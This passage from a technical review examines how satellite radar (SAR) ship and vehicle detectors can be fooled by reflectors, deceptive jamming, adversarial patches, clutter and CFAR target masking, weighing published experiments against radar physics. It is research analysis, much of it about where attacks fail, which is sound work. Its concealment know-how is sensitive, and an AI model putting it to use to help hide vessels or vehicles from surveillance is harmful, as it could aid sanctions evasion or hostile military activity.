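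None of these accounts mentions a neural detector being run on images of the reflectors. Naval News describes software from the company Satim that recognised classes of Russian warship in radar images, but those ships carried painted camouflage, which is meant to deceive optical cameras and people. The demonstration does not show how the software would handle a reflector.

### False echoes in the radar signal

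A transmitter can also receive the radar's pulse, alter it and send it back, so that the processor forms an image of a ship or vehicle where there is only water or ground. Unlike a lone reflector, this technique, called deceptive jamming, can give the false target length and shape. But it can't remove the echo of the ground behind the false target, so a convincing shadow is much harder to produce.

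Pu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scattering Feature-Enhanced Network for SAR Deceptive Jamming Discrimination*, explain another weakness. Each point on a real target enters and leaves the radar beam at its own time. The points of a false target all enter and leave with the transmitter, because that is where the signal comes from. The processor can still focus them in the right place, but their phase drifts relative to that of a real target with a frequency of

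$$\Delta f=\frac{2v\,(y_k-y_J)}{\lambda R_0}$$

where $v$ is the radar's speed, $R_0$ its distance, $y_k$ the position of the false point along the flight path and $y_J$ that of the transmitter. The error grows with the distance between the two. However, a detector that works on the usual Sentinel-1 ship detection product can't check the phase directly, because that product keeps only brightness.

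Pu and colleagues trained networks to tell real targets from false ones. They had no measured examples of deceptive jamming, so they simulated it with four known methods, using MSTAR vehicle images and computer models as templates. Of the 398 test images, 215 showed false targets, so always answering "false" would be right 54 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers they reported at different signal-to-noise ratios. The signal is about a thirtieth as powerful as the noise at −15 decibels and about three times as powerful at 5 decibels.

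| Signal-to-noise ratio | ResNet-50 | New network without its radar module | Full new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 dB | 68.84 | 87.94 | 90.95 |
| −6 dB | 84.92 | 89.45 | 95.48 |
| 5 dB | 94.22 | 93.47 | 97.49 |
| Average of seven levels | 82.91 | 89.95 | 94.97 |

The radar module looks for differences in how real and false targets scatter the pulse. It helped at every noise level, but at 5 decibels the full network's lead over ResNet-50 was only 13 images. All the networks were also trained on examples of false targets. A detector trained only to find vehicles, without such examples, would probably report a well-made false target.

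Every test image was a small scene with the target at its centre, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a detector would find a false target in a wide scene. An accuracy of 95 percent would also be less useful there. Suppose a wide scene has 100 real ships and one false one, and the network misjudges 5 percent of each. It will flag about five real ships as false, along with the one that is, so only about one warning in six will be right.

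The evidence for other defences is similar. *MFE-STN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an added module raised the average F1 score for known target types by 12.19 percent, again on simulated data. *Deceptive jamming detection for SAR based on cross-track interferometry* (Feng, Xu and Wu, 2018) proposes receiving the echoes with two antennas. The phase difference between the antennas is nearly constant across a false target, which distinguishes it from a real one, but the method needs a radar with a second antenna.

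### False ships without an attacker

Radar images contain false ships even when nobody is trying to deceive the detector. Some are copies of real objects, called azimuth ambiguities. The radar works out an object's position along the flight path from the changing frequency of its echo, which it samples once per pulse. It cannot distinguish two frequencies that differ by exactly the pulse rate, much as a spoked wheel can seem to stand still on film. A strong echo that arrives through the edge of the antenna's beam can therefore appear as a fainter copy in the wrong place. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part I* (2020) attributes these copies to the limited pulse rate and strong returns from outside the main beam.

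The displacement follows from the formula for the phase error, with the frequency set equal to the pulse rate $F$:

$$\Delta y=\frac{\lambda R_0 F}{2v}$$

If a radar with a wavelength of 5.5 centimetres sends 1,700 pulses a second while moving at 7,600 metres a second, 850 kilometres from the target, the copy appears about 5.2 kilometres from the original. The copy of a bright building on the coast can therefore look like a ship in open water, where a land mask will not remove it. Because the displacement is predictable, software can check for a brighter original at the expected distance. A neural detector can also learn to recognise the copies, and *An Algorithm for Azimuth Ambiguities Detection in SAR Images Using Faster-RCNN* describes one built with images from Gaofen-3.

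Other false detections are real objects that the detector mistakes for ships. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes Skylight, a free monitoring service whose Faster R-CNN detector searches Sentinel-1 images worldwide. Typical false detections in its radar and optical images are whitecaps, small icebergs and rocky islands. After launch, the team found that the radar detector was also reporting newly built wind turbines in the North Sea as vessels.

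A detector trained on 55,499 labelled vessels reported the turbines as ships, although nobody had optimised them to fool a network. This suggests that a detector would also report a sufficiently bright reflector as a ship, even without adversarial design, if its training data contained no such reflectors. The comparison is loose because a turbine is far larger than a portable reflector.

Skylight's developers reduced such errors in several ways. They give the network older images of the same place so it can learn to ignore objects that never move. This would also help against a reflector left in place for weeks. They discard detections at known platforms and turbines, and use a detailed coastal map to remove small islands. They would also rather miss some vessels than send users after false ones. The service shows a small picture of each detection for a person to check.

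It is hard to say how often false detections remain. In the LS-SSDD-v1.0 experiment on whole Sentinel-1 scenes, 26 percent of reported ships were false even after training on empty background. Beukema and colleagues give an F1 score of 82.7 percent for their radar detector but no separate false alarm rate. If the detector reported false ships as often as it missed real ones, about 17 percent of its reports would be false. If only 5 percent were false, the same score would mean it missed about 27 percent of ships. Skylight listed 54,713 Sentinel-1 detections in one week of April 2025. At those two false detection rates, roughly 9,500 or 2,700 of them would be false, before counting any improvement from the later filters.

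## How large is an adversarial patch compared with what the radar can resolve?

Software can set every pixel of an adversarial patch to any value, but a physical patch on a ship or vehicle can produce only about one independent brightness value per resolution cell in a satellite radar image. In the coarse images that cover wide areas, a ship has room for very little pattern and a vehicle has room for none.

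### What happens inside a resolution cell

A cell on a ship holds many reflecting points, such as rails, hatches and the corners where walls meet the deck. If point $j$ lies at distance $R_j$ and returns an echo of strength $a_j$, a single look at the cell has the brightness

$$I=\left|\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\,e^{-4\pi i R_j/\lambda}\right|^2$$

where $M$ is the number of points and $\lambda$ the wavelength. The exponential gives the stage of its wave cycle at which each echo arrives. Two points of strength 1 produce a brightness of 4 if their echoes line up and 0 if they cancel. With Sentinel-1's wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres, moving one point 1.4 centimetres farther away switches between the two. Fine structure can therefore make a whole cell brighter or darker, but many different arrangements of points give the same total, and the detector has no way to tell them apart.

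Coarser patterns fade gradually. Suppose the average reflectivity of a deck rises and falls smoothly, repeating every $p$ metres, and treat a cell of length $\rho$ as a plain average. The share of the contrast that survives is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\rho/p)}{\pi\rho/p}\right|$$

If $\rho$ is 20 metres, a pattern that repeats every 3 metres keeps 4 percent of its contrast, and one that repeats every 40 metres keeps 64 percent. A 150-metre ship fits fewer than four repeats of the 40-metre pattern.

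Paint would not produce either pattern. A camera records the light that paint reflects, but a coat of ordinary paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, and this radar's 5.5-centimetre waves mostly pass through it to the steel. Black and white squares painted on a steel deck would return nearly the same echo. An attacker would have to change the ship's shape or material, or transmit a signal, to alter the echo.

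The image also distorts the ship's layout. The radar sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a mast is closer to the satellite than its foot, so the top appears shifted toward the radar, an effect called layover. For a point at height $h$, seen at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the shift on the ground is $h/\tan\theta$. ESA lists angles of 32.9, 38.3 and 43.1 degrees for the three strips that make up a wide Sentinel-1 scene. The top of a 30-metre mast would appear 46, 38 or 32 metres out of place, depending on the strip. A pattern spread over a deck, a bridge and a mast would appear rearranged, and the arrangement would be different on another pass.

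### How many values a ship or vehicle offers

Dividing a target's area by the area of a resolution cell gives a rough count of the values an attacker could influence. The table gives this count for a ship of 150 by 25 metres and a vehicle of 7 by 3 metres. The Sentinel-1 resolutions are ESA's figures for its averaged products. *A SAR Dataset of Ship Detection for Deep Learning under Complex Backgrounds* provides the figure for Gaofen-3, and the last row uses an assumed value for a radar with very fine resolution.

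| Image | Resolution | Cells on the ship | Cells on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1, extra-wide mode | 50 by 50 m | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Sentinel-1, usual mode for ship detection | 20 by 22 m | 8.5 | 0.05 |
| Sentinel-1, stripmap mode | 9 by 9 m | 46 | 0.3 |
| Gaofen-3, ultrafine mode | 3 by 3 m | 417 | 2.3 |
| Assumed fine radar | 0.3 by 0.3 m | about 41,700 | 233 |

In the usual Sentinel-1 mode, the ship is slightly wider than one cell, so the eight or nine cells it covers form little more than a single row. It covers about 38 pixels in the image because pixels are 10 metres apart, but neighbouring pixels share most of their echo. If pixel and cell are the same size, a vehicle covers about 23 by 10 pixels at 0.3 metres and barely two pixels at 3 metres. In a Sentinel-1 scene it fills a twentieth of a cell, so the radar cannot resolve any pattern on it.

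More detailed images generally cover less ground. The Gaofen-3 mode with 3-metre cells images a strip 30 kilometres wide, compared with about 250 kilometres for the usual Sentinel-1 mode. Operators who search a large area of sea in few passes therefore tend to use images with coarser cells, which make detailed adversarial patterns less effective but also show less detail of the ship.

Someone with access to the radar data before averaging has more values to work with. ESA's *level 1 single look complex* gives the resolution at that stage as 2.7 to 3.5 metres by 22 metres for the usual mode. The shorter figure is measured along the slanting line of sight and corresponds to about 5 metres on the ground, so the ship would cover about 34 cells, each with stronger speckle. ESA averages five looks to make the product that most ship detectors use, but its radiometric resolution is still 1.7 decibels,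 which means that one standard deviation of speckle changes the brightness by a factor of about 1.5. The attacker therefore has few values and can't set any of them precisely.

The simplified linear detector from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of how much the radar's resolution weakens the attack. An attacker who could shift each pixel by 8 grey levels lowered the ship's score by 4.9, from 2 to −2.9. Suppose the attacker instead has to shift pixels in blocks of four, roughly the number in one Sentinel-1 cell, and the detector's weights are equal in size but random in sign. The four weights in a block then partly cancel, so their combined effect is on average 1.5 times that of a single weight instead of 4 times. The score falls by only 1.84, the confidence is 0.54, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the ship.

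But if neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign, the attacker loses much less to coarse resolution. The best pattern is then smooth, and the attacker only has to brighten or darken large parts of the ship. Coarse resolution therefore protects well against intricate patterns but poorly against crude ones. For example, a metal reflector can brighten one cell even if the reflector is too small for the radar to resolve.

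Detailed patterns may still be possible on large ships in fine-resolution images. Fudan University's *FUSAR-Ship Dataset version 1.0* includes a Gaofen-3 image of a cargo ship 138 metres long and 26 metres wide, with pixels of about 1.1 by 1.7 metres. The ship fills nearly 1,900 pixels, which contain about 400 independent values if the resolution is 3 metres, as in the ultrafine mode. *SDFSD-v1.0* (2024) describes a collection of SAR ship images with sub-metre resolution, in which the 150-metre ship would cover more than 3,750 resolution cells.

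### The published radar patches in metres

Zhang and colleagues compared their attenuation patch with three older patch methods on tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. DPatch and RobustDPatch used patches of 120 by 120 pixels, or 22 percent of the tile. AdvPatch covered 15 percent, the area of a square about 99 pixels on a side. The average ship in this dataset covers 1.73 percent of its tile, so the larger patches have almost 13 times its area.

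The patches would be much larger than ships. At a pixel spacing of 3 metres, the 120-pixel patch would be 360 metres on a side and cover as much area as 35 ships of 150 by 25 metres. At 10 metres, it would be 1.2 kilometres on a side, about three times the length of the longest ships afloat. The 99-pixel patch would be about 300 metres on a side at the finer spacing and 1 kilometre at the coarser one. No ship could carry a patch this large, and one floating beside a ship would be more conspicuous than the ship itself.

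Figures nearer 360 metres are probably more typical, although the published description doesn't give the number of tiles from each source image. There are 210 source images if each polarisation counts separately, which makes the published totals add up. Of these, 98 are Sentinel-1 stripmap images with cells less than 5 metres across, and only 10 come from the usual wide mode. Because the dataset mixes resolutions, a patch with a fixed size in pixels varies in metres from tile to tile. An attack on a real ship would need a patch with a fixed size in metres.

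These randomly placed alternatives lowered the detection score less than the attenuation patch did. The attenuation patch avoids the size problem because the program fits it to the labelled box around each ship.

Even that box can be much larger than the hull. If a ship of 150 by 25 metres lies diagonally in the image, its upright box is about 124 metres on a side, and the hull fills 24 percent of it. In the usual Sentinel-1 mode, the box covers about 35 cells and the hull about 8.5, so an attacker whose patch fills the box controls about four times as many values as one whose patch covers only the hull.

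Zhang and colleagues suggest that a jammer could produce the pattern by sending a signal that the radar processes together with the ship's echo. They expect the resulting image to match the digital patch. The match could hold only for the coarse parts of the pattern, because the processor limits the jammer's signal to the same resolution as the echo. But unlike a change to the hull, a jammer could also alter the image of the water around the ship.

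### Patches on optical overhead images

Researchers have studied patches more in optical images taken from above than in radar images. A camera with fine enough resolution can record a painted pattern directly, but it also loses details smaller than a pixel, so the size of a patch relative to a pixel matters there too. Unlike radar, a camera records colour and its images have no speckle.

*Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem of fixed pixel sizes. The attack optimises one small square for all aircraft, then rescales it according to each aircraft's width and height and places it so that it covers only part of the aircraft. The detector was YOLOv3.

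| Dataset | Average precision, clean | With patch | Fall in points | Recall, clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 93.1 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 97.8 | 51.6 |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 88.1 | 64.2 | 23.9 | 88.2 | 66.7 |
| RSOD | 92.0 | 71.8 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 74.5 |

On DOTA, the patch raised the share of aircraft that the detector missed from about 2 to 48 percent. A version made with YOLOv3 transferred fairly well to other detectors, lowering average precision on DOTA by 23.5 points for YOLOv5 and 20.5 for Faster R-CNN. A DPatch in the top left corner of the same images lowered YOLOv3's average precision by only 1.7 points. Placing the patch on the target probably matters for radar too, since its importance depends on how detectors work and not on the sensor.

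One of Lu and colleagues' tests is more informative about radar than their main result. They varied the size of the square before rescaling it, which changed the number of pixels the program could set but left the patch on the aircraft about the same size.

| Pixels the program could set | Average precision on DOTA |
|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 62.3 |
| 20 by 20 | 54.8 |
| 30 by 30 | 44.9 |
| 40 by 40 | 47.7 |
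| 50 by 50 | 49.0 |

With 100 pixels instead of 900, the patch still had almost two thirds of its effect. Lu and colleagues describe the smallest patch as nearly a single colour, so some of its effect may have come from covering part of the aircraft, but they do not report a test with a plain patch. Even 100 colour pixels have 300 adjustable values, compared with eight or nine for a 150-metre ship in a Sentinel-1 image. The drop in effect from 900 pixels to 100 suggests that an attack with so few values would be weaker, but the table does not show by how much.

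Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, use the word "patch" differently. Their program divides the box around each object into a grid, selects about half the squares, and changes the pixels there by at most 10 grey levels out of 255. The changes are too faint for a printed sticker and are specific to each image. On 800-by-800-pixel tiles from the DIOR dataset, the program altered about 6 percent of the pixels. YOLOv4's mAP fell from 89.5 to 20.3, and its recall from 90.0 to 20.2. The mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN fell from 88.3 to 47.8.

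Choosing the squares carefully mattered less than optimising the pixels within them. When the program picked the squares at random, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 52.8, only 5 points higher than with carefully chosen squares. The attack therefore relied on small changes to many individual pixels. Six percent of an 800 by 800 tile is about 38,000 pixels, each with three colour values.

Changes this small transfer least well to radar, because speckle differs in every new image of a ship and would vary the hull's brightness by much more than 10 grey levels.

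The grid rule would also do little to small ships. For objects of at most 32 by 32 pixels, the main version uses a grid of one square. The published formula halves that number and rounds down to zero, so taken literally it leaves these objects unchanged, though the program may treat them differently. A 150-metre ship in a Sentinel-1 image with 10-metre pixels always falls into this group.

*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, from 2025, is the optical work closest to ship detection. The experiment used the HRSC2016 dataset, which has 1,061 images containing 2,976 ships. The program started with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, scaled it to each ship with a ratio of 0.12, and varied its position and rotation during training. It also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. Unlike the radar experiment with the attenuation patch, this one included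 a patch of random noise as a control.

| Detector | Average precision, no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 99.0 | 92.7 | 38.5 |
| YOLOv5-S | 99.0 | 88.3 | 38.5 |
| YOLOv5-N | 99.0 | 88.8 | 30.9 |

(The paper's text gives clean scores of 94.8 to 96.9, which doesn't affect the comparison much.)

The random patch lowered the score by 6 to 11 points and the optimised one by 60 to 68, so in these images the pattern mattered far more than simply covering part of the image. This is good evidence that optimised patterns can hide ships from a detector in image files, but the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet tested the patch in the physical world.

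A radar couldn't resolve the pattern on a patch of the same relative size. If the ratio of 0.12 refers to area, the patch on a 150 by 25 metre ship would cover 450 square metres, and one cell in the usual Sentinel-1 mode covers 440. The whole patch would therefore become roughly one brightness value, and the optimised patch would differ from random noise only in how bright it made that cell. If the ratio refers to the patch's sides, the patch would fill about an eighth of a cell. The penalty for unprintable colours has no counterpart either, because the radar doesn't record colour.

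The experiment also left out ships that covered less than 0.05 percent of an image, so that each remaining ship had room for a patch. A 150-metre ship covering 38 pixels would barely meet that threshold in a tile of 256 by 256 pixels. In a tile of 800 by 800 pixels, it would cover 0.006 percent and be excluded.

### What resizing does to a patch

Software often resizes a tile before the detector receives it. Wang and colleagues trained their detectors on tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, but the network inputs ranged from 300 by 300 for one version of SSD to 800 by 800 for RetinaNet. At 800 by 800, the 150-metre Sentinel-1 ship grows from 38 pixels to about 366, but it still has only eight or nine independent values because the extra pixels are interpolated. An attacker who edits the enlarged tile can set all 366 pixels separately, which makes the attack look more powerful than any change to the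 ship could be.

Shrinking a tile destroys detail. If an attacker changes a block of four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, and the software then halves the tile's width and height by averaging, the changes cancel out and that part of the pattern vanishes. A patch of 120 by 120 pixels becomes 60 by 60 and still covers 22 percent of the tile, but it has a quarter as many values. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the optimisation and choose a coarser pattern. If the input size is unknown, the attacker can vary it at random during training, though this probably weakens the effect at any single size.

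Resizing may also explain why Lu and colleagues' patches stopped improving above 30 by 30 pixels. If the rescaled patch is about a quarter of the aircraft's width, an aircraft 80 pixels wide gets a patch only 20 pixels wide, which can't show the detail of a 50 by 50 pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the larger patches contained noise-like pixels.

Some software stretches a tile to fit a square input. *SAR Ship Detection Dataset (SSDD)* warns against this because it changes the shape of the ships. If a 500 by 350 image becomes 512 by 512, a square patch of 35 by 35 pixels becomes about 36 by 51, and a ship 40 pixels long and 10 high becomes about 41 by 15. Both the patch and the ship then look different from what the attacker planned, so it isn't obvious whether stretching helps the attacker or the detector.

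In the 2025 ship experiment, the researchers fitted each image into the 640 by 640 pixel input and filled the remaining space with grey bars, which preserved the image's proportions but not its scale. HRSC2016 images range from 300 by 300 to 1,500 by 900 pixels, so a ship 100 pixels long becomes about 213 pixels long in the smallest images and 43 in the largest. The researchers resized the images while preparing the data, so they probably added the patch afterwards, at exactly the size the detector received. A patch on a real ship would also have to work after being resized with the image.

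Radar products go through a similar step before they reach a detector. According to Terrascope's *Sentinel-1 Products*, the processor averages looks and projects the image from the slanting line of sight onto a model of the Earth's surface. The projection calculates new pixel values on a new grid, so a pattern designed pixel by pixel for the original grid would come out blurred. To design a pattern for the final grid, an attacker has to produce echoes that the earlier processing steps will turn into the intended values.

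## How do sea and land clutter change an attack?

The background around a real ship or vehicle changes with the weather, the viewing angle and the radar's noise, so an attack that works in one image may fail in the next. An attacker who edits an image file doesn't face this problem because the background is fixed.

### The brightness of the open sea

Most of the sea's echo comes from small ripples. At the slanting angles that satellites use, a radar responds most strongly to ripples of length

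$$\Lambda=\frac{\lambda}{2\sin\theta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength and $\theta$ the viewing angle from the vertical. At that spacing, the echoes from neighbouring crests differ by one full wavelength over the trip out and back, so they add up. For Sentinel-1's usual mode, the ripples are 4 to 5 centimetres long. Wind raises them quickly, which is why the sea brightens when the wind picks up. It also looks brighter along the wind than across it, and brighter where the radar looks down more steeply. The echo is usually stronger when the radar sends and receives vertically polarised waves than when it sends and receives horizontally polarised ones.

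These changes matter to an attacker because a detector responds to contrast. If a resolution cell on a ship has a radar cross-section of 400 square metres, and the detector finds the ship when it is at least three times as bright as the water, the attacker's task depends on the wind. With the sea values assumed earlier for a Sentinel-1 cell, 4.4 square metres in light wind and 44 in strong wind, the attacker has to remove 97 percent of the ship's echo in light wind but only 67 percent in strong wind. Removing 97 percent in strong wind would leave the ship darker than the sea, which could also be noticeable. An attacker would therefore have to adjust the attenuation to the wind when the satellite passes.

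### A second image of the same ship

Speckle over the sea changes completely between passes because the pattern of ripples changes in well under a second. Speckle over land can partly repeat if the satellite returns to the same position and the ground has not changed, but wind in trees and crops soon alters it.

A ship's own pattern of bright and dark cells also changes from one pass to the next, because no ship holds its heading precisely enough to keep the pattern fixed. If two reflecting points are the same distance from the radar and 20 metres apart along its flight path, a turn of only $\lambda/(2\times 20\text{ m})$, or about 0.08 degrees, takes their echoes through a full cycle of adding up and cancelling.

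The simplified linear detector used earlier shows what new speckle does to a perturbation. It adds up 1,225 pixels with weights of plus or minus 0.0005, and it reports a ship if the score is above zero. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 60, as four-look speckle does at a brightness of 120, the score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}225}\times 60\times 0.0005 = 1.05$$

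Suppose the ship's average score is 2 and the attacker chooses the smallest perturbation that hides it in one image. In a new image with fresh speckle, the score is equally likely to be above or below zero, so the detector finds the ship about half the time. If the attacker instead lowers the score by 2.5 in every image, the detector still finds the ship in about 32 percent of new images. If the attacker lowers it by 4.9, the detector finds the ship in fewer than 1 percent.

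This example favors the attacker, because in a linear detector a perturbation subtracts the same amount from every image's score. In a neural network, the most damaging direction of perturbation depends on the image. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2024), who developed RaLP with its speckle filter, state that speckle makes image-wide attacks much less effective. This can't always be true, since the image-wide attack by Gao and colleagues was very effective on radar images full of speckle. However, Gao and colleagues apparently tested the attack on the same images they had used to compute it, so the speckle was unchanged.

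Zhang and colleagues varied the images while optimising their attenuation patch, using random crops, rotations and brightness factors between 0.7 and 1.4. But a brightness factor scales the ship and the sea together, so the contrast between them stays the same, whereas wind changes that contrast and speckle changes each cell separately. The rotations are not very realistic either, because a radar always displaces tall objects toward itself, and rotating the finished image rotates that displacement too. The 41.3 percent miss rate therefore gives little indication of how often the same patch would hide a ship on another day.

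Motion adds further changes. A ship moving toward or away from the radar shifts the frequency of its echo, so the processor misplaces it along the flight path by

$$\Delta y=\frac{R}{V}\,v_r$$

where $R$ is the distance, $V$ the satellite's speed and $v_r$ the ship's speed along the line of sight. With a distance of 850 kilometres and a satellite speed of 7,600 metres a second, $R/V$ is about 112 seconds. A ship sailing straight away from the satellite's track at 5 metres a second (10 knots), seen at 38 degrees from the vertical, appears about 350 metres from its true position, and often visibly beside its own wake.

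A uniform shift moves a ship and any pattern on it together, but rolling shifts parts of the ship by different amounts. If a ship rolls 5 degrees each way every 10 seconds, a point 20 metres above the roll axis moves at up to 1.1 metres a second. Seen from the side, that point can appear 76 metres from where it would in calm water, while the deck near the axis hardly moves.

Motion along the flight path blurs the ship instead. The blur is roughly $2vT$, where $v$ is the ship's speed in that direction and $T$ the time the radar spends collecting echoes, about $\lambda R/(2V\rho)$ for a resolution of $\rho$. At 5 metres a second this gives:

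| Resolution along the flight path | Collection time | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 0.14 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 m | 1.0 s | 10 m |
| 1 m | 3.1 s | 31 m |

The blur from a ship's motion is negligible in a coarse Sentinel-1 image, but it covers about 30 cells at 1 metre resolution. Fine images have the most room for a detailed pattern, but the ship's motion would also smear the pattern most in these images, unless the operator's software refocuses the ship.

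### Harbours and coasts

Detectors do badly near the shore even without an attack. *LS-SSDD-v1.0* reports results separately for the inshore and offshore parts of its wide Sentinel-1 scenes. The false alarm rates in the table are for detectors whose training data included tiles of empty background.

| Result without an attack | Offshore | Inshore |
|---|---|---|
| Best mAP of 30 detectors | 91.34 | 47.70 |
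| Largest share of ships found by any of them | 93.18% | 54.25% |
| Faster R-CNN, mAP | 89.99 | 46.76 |
| Faster R-CNN, share of reports that are false | 17.18% | 44.04% |
| RetinaNet, share of reports that are false | 4.68% | 10.17% |

The detector that found the most inshore ships still missed 46 percent of them, more than the 41.3 percent that YOLOv5-M missed under the attenuation patch. The comparison is rough because the data and detectors differ, but it suggests that mooring in a harbour can hide a ship about as well as the most relevant published patch. Because the first detector already missed so many inshore ships, an attack could hide at most 54 percent of them from it, compared with 93 percent of offshore ships.

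Newer detectors also do worse inshore, though the gap may be smaller. *AMANet* (2024) reports 68.80 inshore and 76.30 offshore, on a stricter score that averages over several overlap thresholds. It attributes the inshore errors to interference and false detections from the background, and the offshore errors to missed ships that are small and close together.

Ship detectors do worse near land partly because the usual training sets contain too few inshore images, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Balance Scene Learning Mechanism for Offshore and Inshore Ship Detection*. They automatically sorted the SSDD images into inshore and offshore groups, then enlarged the inshore group with copies, rotations and added noise. Accuracy improved, especially inshore. Developers can therefore partly fix a detector's weakness near land, and an attack tuned to that weakness may stop working after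 retraining.

No published study of attacks on ship detectors appears to report inshore and offshore results separately. Gao and colleagues give overall scores for SSDD, although that dataset can be divided into inshore and offshore images, and Zhang and colleagues give overall scores for 100 test images from the SAR-Ship-Dataset.

Two attacks with the same overall score can affect offshore and inshore ships very differently. Suppose 80 of 100 ships are offshore, and the detector finds 93 percent of those and 54 percent of the 20 inshore ships, about 85 in total. An attack that hides half of the detected offshore ships and no inshore ones leaves about 48 ships detected. An attack that hides 44 percent of the detected ships in both areas also leaves about 48, but the first attack would be useless to a ship in port.

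### How a bright object hides a ship from CFAR

A harbour crane can hide a nearby ship from the classical CFAR detector without changing the ship's pixels. The detector's threshold, $\mu_b+k\sigma_b$, depends on the pixels surrounding the one under test, called the reference window. Anything bright in that window raises both $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$, and the ship may then fall below the higher threshold. Engineers call this target masking.

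In this example, the sea again has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and $k$ is still 5. A ship pixel has brightness 400. The reference window contains 100 pixels, some of which belong to a crane with brightness 1,100.

| Crane pixels in the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Ship at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 200 | Found |
| 1 | 110 | 101 | 617 | Missed |
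| 4 | 140 | 197 | 1,125 | Missed |

One bright pixel in a hundred can raise the detection threshold substantially. It raises the mean by only 10, but it increases the standard deviation fivefold, and the detector multiplies the standard deviation by $k$ when it sets the threshold.

Two equally bright ships can hide each other in the same way. If each fills a share $q$ of the other's window and the sea's own variation is small enough to ignore, both disappear when

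$$q>\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

With $k=5$, the limit is 1/26, or about 4 pixels in a window of 100. Raising $k$ to reduce false alarms makes masking easier.

Engineers have long known remedies for masking. The program can discard the brightest pixels in the window before computing the statistics, or use a middle-ranked pixel instead of the mean. Either would leave the threshold in the example close to 200. Masking is also a poor way to conceal a ship in open water, because the bright object will usually trigger its own detection close to the ship.

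### Do neural detectors depend on the surroundings too?

The software that prepares a neural detector's input may cause a similar effect, even though the detector itself doesn't compute a local threshold. Many programs rescale an image so that its brightest pixel has the highest permitted value. If a tile contains only the ship at 400 and the sea at 100, rescaling to a maximum of 255 puts them at 255 and 64, which are 191 grey levels apart. If the tile also contains a building at 4,000, the ship drops to about 26 and the sea to about 6, leaving them only about 19 levels apart. Software that cuts off brightness at a fixed level avoids this.

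Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) encountered this effect with vehicle chips in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*. When they added a simulated reflector that was too strong, the rescaling dimmed the entire vehicle, so they capped the reflector's brightness at that of the vehicle's brightest point. They attacked classifiers, but a detector with the same rescaling step would also receive a dimmed target.

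In the closest experiment on a SAR ship detector, Zhang and colleagues placed patches from rival methods at random positions in the tile. DPatch reduced YOLOv5-M's mAP50 from 97.9 to 90.4 and raised its miss rate from 4.0 to 6.5 percent. AdvPatch, a smaller patch, cut mAP50 to 64.0, raised the miss rate to 30.4 percent and produced 0.668 false boxes per image.

Both patches are much larger than a ship, so they may have caused some of the misses just by covering ships. If ships were spread evenly over the tiles, DPatch would cover about 22 percent of them, and AdvPatch about 15 percent. Covering alone would then raise the miss rate to about 25 percent for DPatch and 18 percent for AdvPatch. DPatch's actual rate was far lower, so it probably covered few ships, and a large foreign pattern elsewhere in the tile barely affected the detector. AdvPatch's rate was 12 points higher than covering alone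 would produce, which could mean that it disrupted the detection of ships it didn't touch. Without the patch positions, these two results don't show how much the surroundings matter.

Training on background has a clearer effect. In the LS-SSDD-v1.0 experiment, adding ship-free tiles cut the share of RetinaNet's inshore detections that were false from 55 to 10 percent. This shows that detectors learn to recognise clutter as well as ships. The experiment didn't vary ships and their surroundings separately, so it doesn't show whether a bright neighbour hides a ship from these detectors as it does from CFAR. *LS-SSDD-v1.0* also warns that models trained on small images of ships have trouble locating ships near strong reflectors in large scenes, because the small images contain little land.

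Researchers could directly test how a nearby bright object affects detection by keeping the ship's pixels fixed, moving the object closer in steps and recording the detector's confidence. No such test of a neural SAR detector seems to have been published.

### Vehicles among buildings and trees

On land, many background objects, such as fences, parked machinery and metal roofs, resemble the target. Suppose an area contains 200 vehicles and 20,000 other bright objects, and a detector finds 90 percent of the vehicles but mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for vehicles. Even without an attack, it reports 180 real vehicles and 200 false ones.

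The length of a vehicle's shadow depends on the viewing angle as well as the vehicle's height. On flat ground, the shadow is about $h\tan\theta$ long, where $h$ is the height and $\theta$ is the viewing angle from the vertical. The MSTAR test images of vehicles were taken from an aircraft looking 15 degrees below the horizontal, so $\theta$ is 75 degrees. At that angle, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of about 9 metres, or about 30 resolution cells. From a satellite at 38 degrees, the same vehicle's shadow is only about 2 metres long. A network that relies on shadows in one kind of image may have little shadow to use in the other, and an attack on the shadow would be equally hard to transfer.

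Trees and buildings can hide a vehicle on their own, and an adversarial pattern on the vehicle then adds almost nothing to the concealment. At the aircraft's shallow angle, a row of trees 15 metres high casts a shadow of 56 metres, and a vehicle inside it returns little or no echo. At the satellite's angle, the roof of a 15-metre building appears 19 metres closer to the radar than its base, so the roof's echo can fall on top of the echo from a vehicle parked in front.

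No one appears to have published an attack on a vehicle detector in full SAR scenes, but researchers have built detectors that could serve as targets. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images*, trained a YOLO network on both small MSTAR chips and large scenes, ran it on parts of each scene and removed duplicate boxes. Their method includes an "adversarial autoencoder", which generates extra training images rather than attacking the detector.

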